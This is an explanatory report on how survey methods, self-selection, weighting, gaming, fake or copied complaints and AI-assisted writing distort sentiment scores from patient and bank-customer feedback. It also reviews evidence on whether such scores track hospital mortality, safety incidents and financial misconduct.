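A hospital can accidentally change which patients comment. Suppose 60% of its patients are older, and 10% of older patients and 30% of younger patients are unhappy. On paper forms, older patients write 70% of the comments, and 16% of commenters are unhappy. If the hospital switches to text messages and older patients then write only 30% of the comments, the share of unhappy commenters rises to 24%, although care has not changed.

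Differences between survey methods can be large. Sizmur, Graham and Walsh (2015), in *Influence of patients’ age and sex and the mode of administration*, analysed FFT answers from 38,998 inpatients and 29,610 emergency patients at 32 English hospitals, using the net score the NHS then published, which ran from −100 to +100. Online answers scored 22 points below postcards for inpatients and 18 points below for emergency patients. Telephone answers scored 9 points above postcards for emergency patients. A hospital that moved half of its inpatient answers from postcards to an online form could expect its inpatient score to fall by about 11 points.

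These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, so a change in the age mix cannot explain them. They may exist partly because different kinds of people answer online, and partly because the same person answers differently once at home. NHS England's *Review of the Friends and Family Test* (2014) found lower scores at hospitals that collected more answers after patients had left. A sentiment chart can't distinguish between these two causes, and neither cause reflects a change in care.

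The safest way to switch methods is to run both at once for a few months, assigning patients to each at random. The gap between the two groups measures the effect of the method, and staff can allow for it or start a new chart. NHS England concluded that a hospital could compare its own scores over time only if it kept collecting them in the same way. Even then, the score on an average ward had to move by about 30 points before the change was statistically significant.

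### Weighting

Weighting corrects for a known imbalance by counting some responses more heavily than others. After the switch to text messages, older patients are 60% of the hospital's patients but only 30% of the people who comment. The hospital gives each of their comments a weight of 60 ÷ 30 = 2, and each younger patient's comment a weight of 40 ÷ 70 = 0.57. The estimated share of unhappy patients falls from 24% to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. The old paper comments, weighted the same way, also give 18%, so the false rise disappears.

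Weighting makes the result more accurate but less precise, because a few comments now count for a lot. Here, 1,000 weighted comments carry as much information as 700 equally weighted ones. If older patients had written only 5% of the comments, each of theirs would have counted twelve times, and a few unusual comments could have changed the overall result.

The calculation assumes that, within each age group, the patients who comment are as happy as those who don't. If silence depends on the experience itself, that assumption fails. The hospital's weighted figure of 18% could then be far from the truth, as this table shows for the same 1,000 comments:

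| Within each age group, unhappy patients are | Older patients unhappy | Younger patients unhappy | All patients unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely to comment as others | 18% | 46% | 29% |
| As likely to comment | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| Twice as likely to comment | 5% | 18% | 10% |

In the top row, weighting moves the estimate further from the true 29%, from 24% to 18%. The hospital cannot tell from its comments which row applies. The top row is more likely if some patients were too ill to write or had given up on the hospital, and the bottom row is more likely if some patients write only when they are angry.

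The vaccine surveys show this problem in practice. The Census survey weighted its results by age, sex, education and race, but overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May 2021. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, to roughly copy the Facebook survey's method. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. How the organisers recruited people mattered more than the weights. People who distrusted vaccines may also have been less willing to answer surveys, whatever their age or education.

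Weighting also requires the hospital to know who commented. It knows the ages of its patients, but the anonymous FFT does not routinely record respondents' age, sex or ethnicity. NHS England said in 2014 that it could not adjust the scores for this reason, and noted that extra questions might put people off answering. More than a decade later, Potter and colleagues were still recommending a trial of collecting such data. The problem is worse for review sites, because nobody knows who reads them and decides not to write. Banks can weight complaints more easily, because their records usually contain the customer's age, products and history.

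Weighting cannot correct for the absence of a group that sends no comments, such as patients who died before the survey went out, because there are no comments to weight.

Background records can also help test whether a sample is representative. A hospital that can link comments to patients can compare commenters with all patients on something it records for everyone, such as emergency admission or length of stay. A clear mismatch proves that the sample is unrepresentative. A match is weaker evidence that it is representative, because the two groups may still differ in their opinions.

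### Asking the people who stayed silent

The hospital with 10,000 patients could learn directly what silent patients think by phoning a random 300 of the 9,000 who did not comment. In that example, about 19.3% of the silent patients are unhappy, compared with 26% of those who commented. Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.1 × 26% + 0.9 × 19.3% = 20%, the true share. With 300 answers, the margin of error is about four points, which is larger than the margin around the original 26%, but the range now includes the true share.

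Follow-up gives a wrong estimate when the people who never answer differ from those who answer the second time. Suppose only half of the 300 pick up the phone, and 15% of those who answer are unhappy. The estimate becomes 0.1 × 26% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 16%, which is too low. Phoning can also distort the answers, since patients in the FFT study gave higher scores by phone than on postcards. To separate this effect from a real difference, the hospital could phone some of the patients who already commented and see whether their answers improve.

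A second approach is to survey a small random sample of all patients alongside the comments and use it as a benchmark. If all 400 patients in such a sample answered, the hospital would know the share of unhappy patients to within about four points without using the comments. In practice, some won't answer. If the hospital invites 1,000 random patients and 40% respond, the relevant f is 0.4, the response share among those invited. With the same ρ of 0.05, the error is about 2.4 points, compared with 6 points for the comments. Bradley and colleagues partly attribute the Axios-Ipsos survey's accuracy to this effect. About half of the panel members it invited responded, so self-selection at that stage acted on about 2,000 people rather than the whole adult population.

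The hospital can then weight its comments to match the anchor survey. If 20% of surveyed patients are unhappy but 26% of commenters are, it gives each unhappy comment a weight of 20 ÷ 26, or 0.77, and each of the others a weight of 80 ÷ 74, or 1.08. Since June 2021, one American polling panel has similarly weighted its COVID-19 surveys so that their vaccination rate matches the CDC's.

Such an adjustment corrects the number of unhappy patients but can still misrepresent why they are unhappy. Those who comment may complain mostly about parking, while those who stay silent may have been too frightened to complain about a nurse. The anchor must also measure the same thing as the comments. A survey rating of 6 out of 10 and a comment that software labels negative are different measures, so a gap between them may have nothing to do with who responded.

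English hospitals could use the national inpatient survey to correct for skew in their comments, but NHS England noted in 2014 that the survey's results took about six months to arrive and did not cover individual wards. A hospital therefore has to assume that the gap it measured last year between its comments and the survey still applies this month, which is doubtful if it has since changed how it collects comments.

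### Combining human and machine labels

Meng's formula assumes that the recorded answers are correct, but sentiment labels are often wrong. If the hospital's software had the sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9 used in earlier examples, it would label about 28% of the comments negative, when 26% are. Correcting the labelling errors would bring the figure down to 26%, but not to the 20% of patients who are unhappy.

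Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method dating from 2023, corrects machine labels with a small number of human ones. Staff label a random sample of comments that the model has labelled too, and use the average disagreement to adjust the model's total:

estimate = model's share on the unread comments + (human share − model's share on the comments staff read)

Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 comments and staff read a random 500. They label 130 of them negative (26%), and the model labels 145 negative (29%). The model labels 28% of the 9,500 unread comments negative. The corrected estimate of the negative share is 28% + (26% − 29%) = 25%.

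The 500 human labels would give an unbiased estimate on their own, so adding the model improves only precision. If the model and staff disagreed on 67 of the 500 comments, the margin of error would be 3.3 points, compared with 3.8 for the human labels alone. If they disagreed on only 20, it would be about 2 points, as precise as roughly 1,900 human labels alone. A poor model would improve precision very little, but it would not bias the result.

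The 500 comments have to be a random sample of the same set of comments, because a sample from last year could give the wrong adjustment. The method also treats staff labels as correct, so if staff misread a dialect, the final figure will include their mistake.

The more serious limit is that the 25% describes only the people who commented, and reading a random sample of comments can't show how other patients felt. To describe all patients, the hospital would need a prediction for each one, for example from waiting times, cancelled appointments and readmissions in its records, and true answers from a random survey of patients. It could then apply the same formula to all patients instead of all comments, and the records would make the estimate from a small survey more precise. But if many of the patients chosen for the survey did not reply, the hospital would again have to guess whether they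 were less happy than those who did.

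## Can feedback be gamed, or written by machines?

The calculations so far assumed that each comment came from one real patient or customer, in that person's own words, and that the organisation did not influence who commented. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and software that labels the comments will not detect the error.

### Asking the right people at the right moment

An organisation can raise its scores without anyone lying. Suppose a ward discharges 200 patients a month and 40 of them are unhappy. If staff hand every patient a card and everyone answers, 80% of the answers are positive. If staff skip half of the unhappy patients, perhaps because the moment seems too tense to hand over a form, 160 out of 180 answers are positive, or 89%. In Meng's formula, the staff have made ρ, the correlation between being unhappy and responding, negative.

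When and where an organisation asks for feedback has a similar effect. Inpatients give higher scores on postcards than online, so a hospital could raise its scores by asking at the bedside. A bank can do the same by asking for a star rating in its app just after a payment goes through.

Hospitals have a lot of room to game the Friends and Family Test because they choose how to collect answers and how hard to promote it. Since 2020 they no longer have to collect answers from inpatients and emergency patients at discharge or within 48 hours of it, as Potter and colleagues explain. This flexibility helps patients who need time before they can say what they think, but it also means two hospitals with identical care can publish different scores. This matters more if money depends on the answers. The NHS plans to pilot payments that patients can withhold, and Picker's *Patient Power Payments* (2026)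 warns that providers could end up "rewarded or penalised for how they collect data".

The FFT is also open to cruder methods because it is anonymous and anyone can answer repeatedly. If 38 of a ward's 40 answers are positive, it scores 95%. Ten more answers, all negative, from one angry patient would lower the score to 76%. If a member of staff instead added 60 positive answers, it would rise to 98%. Participants in Potter and colleagues' discussions knew of dissatisfied complainants using the test vexatiously, but had no figures for how often this happens.

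Gaming is hard to detect from the public data. Since the NHS stopped publishing response rates in 2020, an outsider can only look for a jump in the number of responses while patient numbers stay flat, and a new text-message system would cause the same jump. Potter and colleagues suggest letting patients answer through the NHS App, which could limit each patient to one answer per visit, but patients would have to trust that nobody on the ward could see who wrote what.

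### Fake reviews and organised campaigns

People who post on public review sites may never have used the service they review. The Transparency Company, an American firm that detects fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024 and judged nearly 14% of them likely to be fake. That figure pools three industries and depends on the firm's own detection software, so it is only a rough guide to reviews of clinics.

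The US and the UK both now have specific rules against fake reviews. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule, in force since October 2024, bans businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or never used the service, including AI-generated ones. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. But the Commission has no authority over banks and little over non-profits, which run many American hospitals. It can still pursue the brokers who sell fake reviews.

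In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and reviews that hide a payment or other reward since April 2025. Sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. An investigation it began under older law led Google and Amazon to promise in 2025 that they would do more to detect fake reviews and penalise businesses that use them. The Act covers dealings between traders and consumers, so it fits reviews of a bank or a private clinic better than answers to the FFT.

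Real people can also distort feedback by acting together, which Picker calls "brigading". A campaign group might, for instance, urge a clinic's patients to withhold its payment. Participants may not know that they are misleading anyone. In early 2025, TikTok influencers told followers to complain to the CFPB to get a cheque from a non-existent settlement with the payment service Zelle, and some charged for their help. The CFPB received roughly 15,000 complaints about Zelle in two months, according to the company that runs Zelle (American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff*). On a chart, the rise would have looked like a sudden crisis at Zelle, but much of it probably came from the rumour.

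### Copied complaints at the CFPB

The largest surge in complaints has been about credit reports, the records of borrowing and repayment that US lenders check before making a loan. Under US law, a credit bureau (a company that compiles these reports) must investigate entries that consumers dispute and delete those it can't verify. Credit repair firms charge people to get damaging entries removed. Some of these firms send disputes through the CFPB's complaint portal instead of directly to the bureaus, and many of the disputes are worded identically.

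The CFPB received about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 1.7 million in 2023 and 6.6 million in 2025, and 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reporting (CFPB, *Consumer Response Annual Report*, 2026). The agency blames the increase on credit repair firms, influencers and AI tools that act for individuals. It says it can't rely on the data to accurately reflect the market or consumers' experiences until it fixes the portal's problems (CFPB).

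How much of the flood is abuse is in dispute, partly because the available figures count different things:

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own returns to the CFPB, 2025 | Complaints sent to companies that they returned as suspected fraud or the work of an unauthorised third party | About 9% |
| Frank on Fraud | Published complaint texts from 2025 that match another word for word | 59.3% |
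| US Chamber of Commerce | Credit bureau complaints that it says come from credit repair firms | 95–98% |

The first figure is probably too low. One credit bureau made more than 90% of the fraud returns, and the CFPB found that companies used the categories for returned complaints differently. The third figure comes from Mullins, who doesn't explain how it was calculated. Mullins was writing for a business lobby whose members include firms that people complain about.

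The middle figure is the most informative. It comes from a fraud specialist who analyzed the 17 million complaints in the CFPB's public database with the help of Claude Fable (Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026)). In 2015, 3.2% of published texts matched. But the 724,000 matching texts in 2025 imply that only about 1.2 million texts were published, less than a fifth of that year's complaints, and the complaints without published texts may differ.

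A copied complaint can also be true. Someone with a real error on a credit report may use a template because it sounds official. The three national credit bureaus said they corrected reports or gave other non-financial relief in response to 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Some of those corrections must have fixed real errors, though a bureau may also delete an accurate entry because checking it costs more than deleting it. The Consumer Federation of America published a statement saying that the complaints "represent real families facing real financial harm".

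Credit repair can't explain the whole rise either, because complaints about everything else grew roughly fourfold, from about 200,000 in 2019 to 830,000 in 2025. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) mentions two ordinary explanations: more people have heard of the agency, and people on tight budgets can't overlook a wrongful charge.

The CFPB now checks the email address and phone number of anyone who opens an account online, and tells people to dispute errors with the credit bureaus before complaining to it. These steps should stop some copied complaints, and probably some genuine ones too. In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing the texts of complaints, saying they give only one side (Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). ProPublica journalists had used the texts to investigate lenders (Jacobs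 (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers*). Outsiders will no longer be able to look for evidence of abuse, such as copied texts, in new complaints.

### Complaints written with AI

The best estimate of AI use in financial complaints comes from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), in which Liang, Zhang and colleagues analysed 687,241 CFPB complaints from 2022 to 2024. They estimated the share of AI text in the whole collection from word frequencies. They did not try to identify individual chatbot-written complaints, which is very unreliable for short texts.

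The idea works even with one word. Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences that people write and 5% of sentences that a language model writes. If it appears in 1.8% of sentences in new complaints, the AI share is:

(1.8 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 20%

The actual method combines many words and finds the share that best fits all of them.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the true share was close to zero, the method estimated 1.5%. Its estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. Liang and colleagues also tested the method on mixtures they had made themselves, and its estimates were always about two points too high. For example, it estimated 12.2% for a mixture with 10% AI text. An estimate of 17.7% therefore suggests a true share of about 16%. The method could also underestimate the share by a larger margin, because it misses AI text that people have edited heavily or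 that imitates human writing well. The data also stop in 2024, before chatbots became as good or as common as they are now.

The figure measures the amount of AI text, not the number of people who used AI. A credit repair firm that drafted one letter with ChatGPT and sent it a thousand times could add as much AI text as a thousand customers who each asked it for help with their spelling.

In healthcare, the evidence consists mostly of professionals' accounts. Medical Protection's *Medics seeing surge in AI-generated complaints, says indemnity body* (2026) reports that members of the organisation, which defends doctors against complaints and claims, are receiving long, complicated letters. Its white paper describes complaints to UK general practices of seven pages or more, and one of its staff has seen 25-page legal threats citing arguments that may not exist (Pulse). Hospital complaints teams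 describe letters of dozens of pages containing invented information (HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints*). The British pharmacy regulator received 9,928 concerns in 2025–26, about a third more than the year before, and noted a "sharp increase" in AI-generated ones (Bone (2026), in *‘Sharp increase’ in AI-generated complaints*). None of these accounts measures the share of complaints written by AI, and staff remember very long letters better than short ones that AI has edited.

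Some English GPs now ask patients to complain in their own words. They accept that ChatGPT can help people organise their thoughts, but warn that it can add untrue details, so the practice has to phone the patient to check and takes longer to reply (Pye, 2026, *‘Please complain in your own words’ rather than relying on AI*).

For people who struggle to write a formal letter, though, AI help may be why they complain at all. In the FCA's survey, three quarters of UK account holders with a problem never complained, many because it seemed too difficult. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI text in complaints from areas where fewer people have degrees (19.9%, against 17.4% elsewhere), which is unusual for a new technology. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023), a study of more than a million CFPB complaints, found that those written with AI help were more likely to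 win relief, and its experiments suggested that clearer writing was part of the reason. Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* suggests that chatbots may be one cause of the recent rise in cases at the UK's main complaints services.

AI can also keep people from complaining. Research for the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, found that AI was more likely to steer people away from complaining than towards it (Rose (2026), in *LeO*). If the same holds for banks, chatbot advice now helps determine which grievances a bank hears about, and some of the people it deters will have had a good case.

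### What this does to a sentiment model

A chatbot tends to turn an angry message into a polite, formal one. Someone who would have typed "absolutely disgusted, nobody rang me back" may send a paragraph about "a failure to respond within a reasonable timeframe". A tool that relies on a word list would lose its strongest clue, and a model trained on older complaints might label the message neutral. The rewriting could also help a model, because chatbots state the grievance clearly and avoid sarcasm. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites research showing measurable differences in the language of AI-assisted complaints, but those differences don't show whether sentiment labels become more or less negative.

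A calculation gives a sense of the size. Suppose 30% of a bank's messages are negative and its model has a specificity of 0.9. Its sensitivity is 0.8 for messages that people wrote themselves but only 0.6 for those that AI polished:

| Share of messages that AI polished | Negative share on the dashboard |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| 18% | 30% |
| 50% | 28% |

At the level of chatbot use that Liang and colleagues measured, the effect is small. At 50%, the bank would seem to have improved even though only its customers' writing had changed. The false improvement would be larger for whichever group uses chatbots most.

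Length becomes misleading as well. A long complaint used to suggest that someone cared enough to spend an evening writing it, but a machine may now write one in seconds. At 500 words a page, a 25-page letter has 12,500 words, as many as about 700 average comments at Alexandra Hospital. A chart that counts words instead of complaints would give that letter as much weight as those 700 comments.

Copied complaints cause a different kind of error. When 1,000 people write their own comments, a model's mistakes partly cancel out, but when 600 of them submit the same template, the model labels all 600 copies right or all 600 wrong. The usual margin of error is then far too small, because it counts each copy as a separate piece of evidence. An analyst can group identical texts, label each one once and report the number of copies separately, so that people who used a template still count. Exact matching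 won't catch every copy, because AI can easily reword them.

Comments that staff labelled before 2023 are no longer a fair test of a model that now reads AI-assisted text, so staff need to label a fresh random sample from time to time. This shows whether the model still interprets comments correctly, but not whether the writers were genuine. The best protection against fake feedback is the small random survey of all patients or customers, provided that someone outside the ward or branch draws the list, so that staff can't choose who is on it and a campaign can't add names.

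## Do the scores track good care and fair treatment?

Even if every comment came from a real patient and the software labelled each one correctly, a hospital with positive comments could give poor care, because patients may thank staff without knowing about a mistake in their care.

People who rely on a sentiment score may be assuming that the label matches what the writer meant, that the score matches other measures of people's experience, or that it matches outcomes such as injuries, deaths or financial loss. Each assumption needs its own evidence. Comparing a model's labels with human ones tests only the first assumption, and the best models now get the writer's meaning right on clear-cut text. The other two are questions of construct validity, which is whether a score measures what its users think it measures.

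### Agreement with other measures of experience

In 2010 patients left 6,412 comments about hospitals on the main NHS website, and many also rated the hospital there. In *Use of Sentiment Analysis for Capturing Patient Experience From Free-Text Comments*, Greaves, Ramirez-Cano and colleagues (2013) trained a word-count classifier on 13,802 comments from other years. They then used it to predict from the 2010 comments whether each writer would recommend the hospital, whether they found it clean and whether they felt staff had treated them with dignity.

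They checked the predictions against the writers' own ratings and against the national inpatient survey, which about 60,000 randomly chosen patients had answered. For the survey comparison, they ranked all 161 acute hospital trusts in England once by the comments and once by the survey, then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

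| Subject | Agreement with the writer's own rating | Correlation with the survey, across trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall view of the hospital | 89% | 0.46 |
| Dignity and respect | 84% | 0.51 |
| Cleanliness | 81% | 0.37 |

The two columns use different scales, so 0.46 is not a drop in accuracy from 89%. But it still leaves a lot of disagreement between the comments and the survey. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 18 of the survey's 40 worst trusts would also be among the 40 worst in the comments, compared with 10 by chance. A regulator that used the comments to choose 40 trusts to inspect would then miss more than half of those it would have chosen using the survey.

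Some of the disagreement comes from having only about 40 comments per trust. The survey is also imperfect, because half of the people contacted didn't reply.

Norman and colleagues found much stronger correlations in Norway. For each of 2,985 family doctors on the rating site Legelisten.no, they compared the shares of positive and negative comments with the doctor's average star rating. The correlation was 0.84 for positive comments and −0.89 for negative ones. In the national survey, which had enough comments for only 46 doctors, the correlations with general satisfaction were 0.83 and −0.85.

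These figures are weak evidence about the doctors, because the same person writes the text and picks the stars, usually within a few minutes and in the same mood. A patient who is furious about a parking fine may leave an angry comment and one star. If a doctor's relatives, none of them patients, posted ten glowing five-star reviews, the text and the stars would agree perfectly. The correlations are evidence that the labels match the reviewers' opinions, but they can't show that other patients share those opinions.

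A comparison with other patients gave much lower figures. *Web-Based Public Ratings of General Practitioners in Norway* (Bjertnæs, Iversen and colleagues, 2023) compared online star ratings of 46 doctors with a separate survey of the same doctors' patients. The overall star rating correlated at only 0.38 with the survey's overall question. Correlations were higher for concrete matters, at 0.62 for waiting time in the office, 0.51 for reaching the practice by phone and 0.54 to 0.58 for other staff.

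None of these studies compared the website's comments directly with the survey. As a rough guess, the correlation between them would be about 0.32 (0.84 × 0.38) if the comments relate to the survey only through what they share with the star ratings.

The match was poor for several reasons. The doctors averaged about 14 online ratings each, against about 120 survey replies, and 24 doctors had fewer than ten online ratings, so chance played a large part. Only 11% of the reviewers who gave their age were over 60, compared with 34% of the patients in the national survey sample. Reviewers also gave nearly identical answers to five questions about the doctor, including whether the doctor listened and whether they trusted the advice, so they seem to have formed one general impression and repeated it. Bjertnæs and colleagues urge caution in interpreting the ratings.

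Better evidence for the Norwegian model comes from comparing groups of patients. Norman and colleagues predicted that groups who had reported worse experiences in earlier surveys would write more negative comments, and they mostly did. Patients who didn't usually see their own doctor had 14 times the odds of writing a negative comment instead of a positive one. Patients who had been with the same doctor for 16 years or more had about a fifth of the odds of new patients.

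In the same test, patients in poor mental health had 1.7 times the odds of a negative comment compared with patients whose mental health was middling. They may receive worse care, or they may describe the same care more negatively. Either way, a doctor who treats many of them could have a poor score, which makes it harder to compare doctors.

Facebook ratings of hospitals give a similar picture. *The value of Facebook in nation-wide hospital quality assessment* (Bjertnaes, Iversen and colleagues, 2019), from the same Norwegian institute, compared the ratings of 54 hospitals with a national patient survey. The correlation with the survey's combined score was 0.48 after adjustment for differences between the hospitals' patients. It was 0.72 for the 16 hospitals with an official page and 0.36 for the 38 with only an unofficial one. Leaving out five hospitals with five or fewer ratings raised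 the 0.36 to 0.59, so requiring a minimum number of ratings matters a good deal.

The text on the unofficial pages was of little use. Two researchers read 484 of the posts and found that 85% contained no opinion about the care. Many only mentioned that the writer was at the hospital. In their Facebook study, Bjertnaes and colleagues recommend publishing such ratings only next to proper survey results.

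*Online patient feedback as a measure of quality in primary care* found a moderate correlation between online feedback about general practices in one area of England and both the national GP survey and the Friends and Family Test. Together, these studies suggest that comments and ratings contain some information about what other patients experienced, but too little to rank most hospitals or doctors with confidence.

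### Safety and deaths

Researchers often test whether feedback tracks the quality of medical care by comparing it with hospital mortality. In England they usually use the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), which divides the number of deaths among a trust's patients by the number expected from how ill they were. A trust with 1,100 deaths where 1,000 were expected has a SHMI of 1.1. The SHMI is a crude measure of care because poor record-keeping distorts it and most patients who die would have died in any hospital. So feedback could reflect care quite well and still be only weakly related to the SHMI.

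Reader and Gillespie (2020), in *Stakeholders in safety*, compared four kinds of patient feedback with the SHMI at 59 trusts. Their data included 2,017 formal complaints, averaging nearly 1,300 words each. A program used a word list to score the tone of each complaint. Two trained psychology graduates read every complaint and recorded each problem, grading clinical errors and neglect from 1 (minor) to 3 (severe) and problems such as car parking as 0.

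| Feedback measure | Correlation with the SHMI |
|---|---|
| Scores from the national patient survey | −0.01 |
| Number of complaints per 1,000 admissions | 0.08 |
| Tone of the complaints | −0.12 |
| Severity of the clinical problems in them | 0.27 |

Only the severity of the clinical problems had a statistically significant relation to mortality. The tone of a complaint also depends on the writer's style and on any non-clinical problems. "The food was disgusting and the car park is a disgrace" is far more negative than "My father was given another patient's tablets and I would be grateful for an explanation". A word list, or a much better model that judges only tone, would rank the first complaint as worse, although the second matters more for safety.

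The finding is modest by itself, since a correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the differences between trusts. The study also tested several measures, so one could look significant by chance. The trusts supplied the complaints themselves, about 34 each, and the analysis leaves out 78 of the 137 trusts that the researchers approached.

A much larger study by the same researchers makes this more convincing. In *Online patient feedback as a safety valve*, Gillespie and Reader (2022) analysed 146,685 online comments about 134 English trusts from 2013 to 2019. Their software estimated how likely each comment was to describe a safety incident, rather than scoring its tone. It detected 98% of the incidents, and 69% of the comments it flagged did describe one. Trusts whose comments scored higher tended to have higher mortality (p < 0.001).

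The measure had almost no correlation with the incidents that staff reported (−0.04 to 0.19), so the comments contained information that the hospitals' own reporting systems lacked. Patients often described the incidents in their comments as unnoticed by staff (89%) or unresolved (21%). According to LSE, where both researchers work, many patients had already tried to raise the problem inside the hospital and went online as a last resort.

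Software may also help to check whether hospitals respond. A study that the charity Patient Safety Learning summarised in October 2026 found that a large language model could reliably judge whether a hospital's reply engaged with a patient's safety report. The results were inconclusive on whether the model could also recognise that the hospital had learned something, which matters because a hospital can write a courteous reply without changing anything on the ward.

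The Friends and Family Test does worse than the online incident measure. Borrelli, Birch and Spencer (2023), in *How does staff and patient feedback on hospital quality relate to mortality*, compared three years of the test's results at 128 English trusts with the SHMI and found no significant relation. Nearly all patients recommend their trust, so scores varied little and any relation would have been hard to detect. The percentage of staff who would recommend their own trust, 76.8% on average, was weakly related to mortality and explained about 4% of the variation. Nurses and doctors can see understaffing and mistakes that patients can't, which may explain the difference.

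Earlier studies of the patient test had mixed results. One found a small but significant correlation with the SHMI in the test's first year. *Can staff and patient perspectives on hospital safety predict harm-free care?* (Lawton, O'Hara and colleagues, 2015) found no relation with safety outcomes, but it covered only 33 wards.

Results from Facebook even point in opposite directions. *Social Media and Rating Sites as Tools to Understanding Quality of Care*, a review, describes a study of 40 US hospitals in which those with more "Likes" had lower 30-day mortality. In the Norwegian study, the correlation between Facebook ratings and 30-day mortality was +0.31 across 44 hospitals, which, taken at face value, means that better-rated hospitals had higher mortality. The researchers don't discuss the direction of the correlation, and it wasn't significant among official pages or unofficial pages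 alone. Small hospitals also had better ratings than large ones, so the ratings may partly reflect size.

### Infections, readmissions and inspections

Patients can sometimes see the conditions that lead to harm, such as a dirty ward. *Associations Between Web-Based Patient Ratings and Objective Measures of Hospital Quality* (Greaves et al., 2012) compared ratings on the NHS website with official statistics. Hospital trusts with better ratings tended to have fewer deaths and emergency readmissions, and those that patients rated as cleaner tended to have fewer infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. The associations were modest, and the study used ratings, not comments.

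The Norwegian Facebook study found no significant relation between ratings and readmission (a correlation of 0.12).

Feedback may be more useful for deciding where to inspect first. Griffiths and Leaver (2018), in *Wisdom of Patients*, combined comments and ratings from the NHS website, the feedback site Patient Opinion, Facebook and Twitter into one running score for each hospital. They compared the score on the first day of each of 456 inspections with the regulator's later verdict, and found that hospitals with higher scores tended to receive better verdicts. Because the score came before the inspection, the verdict can't have influenced it. But inspectors also talk to patients and consider how staff treat them, so the scores and verdicts may agree partly because both reflect bedside manner.

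### Why satisfied patients had higher mortality

The best-known challenge to satisfaction as a measure of care is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012) by Fenton, Jerant and colleagues. It used a national US survey that asked adults how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and gave them enough time, and how they rated their care overall. For 36,428 of them, the researchers could also check death records over the following years.

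The most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of dying than the least satisfied quarter, after adjustment for age, illnesses, self-reported health and other factors. The margin of uncertainty was wide, from 5% to 53%. The most satisfied patients also spent about 9% more on prescription drugs and were more likely to go into hospital. One possible explanation is that some doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs they don't need, some of which do harm.

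Another explanation is that illness leads to both the higher satisfaction and the deaths. Seriously ill people see their doctors often, may get longer appointments and may come to value their doctors more. The adjustment for health removes this effect only as far as a survey can measure how ill someone is.

Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) tested the finding with the same survey in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. They separated deaths that good medical care can often prevent from deaths that it can't, and found the relation only in the second group. If satisfied patients were dying from unnecessary treatment or poor care, the relation should have appeared among the preventable deaths. More than half of the patients moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so one year's answer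 is a poor guide to someone's care over several years. Of the five survey questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly related to mortality, which fits the idea that doctors spend longer with sicker people.

This reply makes it unlikely that satisfaction leads to deaths. But it doesn't show that satisfaction measures medical quality, since the survey scores still failed to identify patients at lower risk.

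Fenton and colleagues' result is also consistent with the English findings, because their study compared individuals and the English studies compared hospitals. Seriously ill patients might be more grateful than others in every hospital, even if the best hospitals have happier patients and fewer deaths.

### Misconduct and loss in banking

Little published research tests the sentiment of bank customers' comments against misconduct or financial loss. The closest evidence concerns complaints about financial advisers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of US advisers had misconduct on their records. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit further misconduct.

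The records include disputes that the firm settled or the customer won, as well as regulators' penalties and dismissals. So complaints that someone has examined and found to have substance help predict misconduct, but we can infer little from this about the tone of unexamined complaints. Similarly, Reader and Gillespie found that in hospitals the severity of the problem mattered and the anger in the wording didn't.

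A bank can also mistreat customers on a large scale without causing many complaints. In 2016 the CFPB fined Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, after its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. The bank's own analysis identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. Only about 85,000 of the deposit accounts and 14,000 of the cards had incurred fees, so roughly 95% of the total produced no charge that a customer could notice on a statement.

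Some customers lose a lot of money without knowing it. In 2019 the FCA reported on car loans where the dealer could set the interest rate and earned more commission for a higher one. On a typical four-year loan of £10,000, a customer could pay about £1,100 more in interest. The FCA banned the arrangement in 2021, but large numbers of customers complained only years later, after claims firms and the press had publicised it. Until then, buyers who liked the car and the salesman could easily have left five-star reviews, unaware of the commission arrangement.

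Poor-value insurance is even harder to notice. Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers the difference between what someone paid for a car and what the main insurer pays if it is stolen or destroyed in a crash. The FCA found that insurers were paying out only about 6% of premiums in claims. Most buyers never claim, so they could be satisfied with the insurance and never find out how little they were getting for their money.

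To see what this does to a dashboard, imagine that an app fault and a hidden loan commission each affect 10,000 customers of the same bank. One customer in ten who notices a problem comments on it, and the software catches 80% of the negative comments:

| | App fault | Hidden commission |
|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Customers who notice | 9,000 | 100 |
| Customers who comment | 900 | 10 |
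| Comments labelled negative | 720 | 8 |

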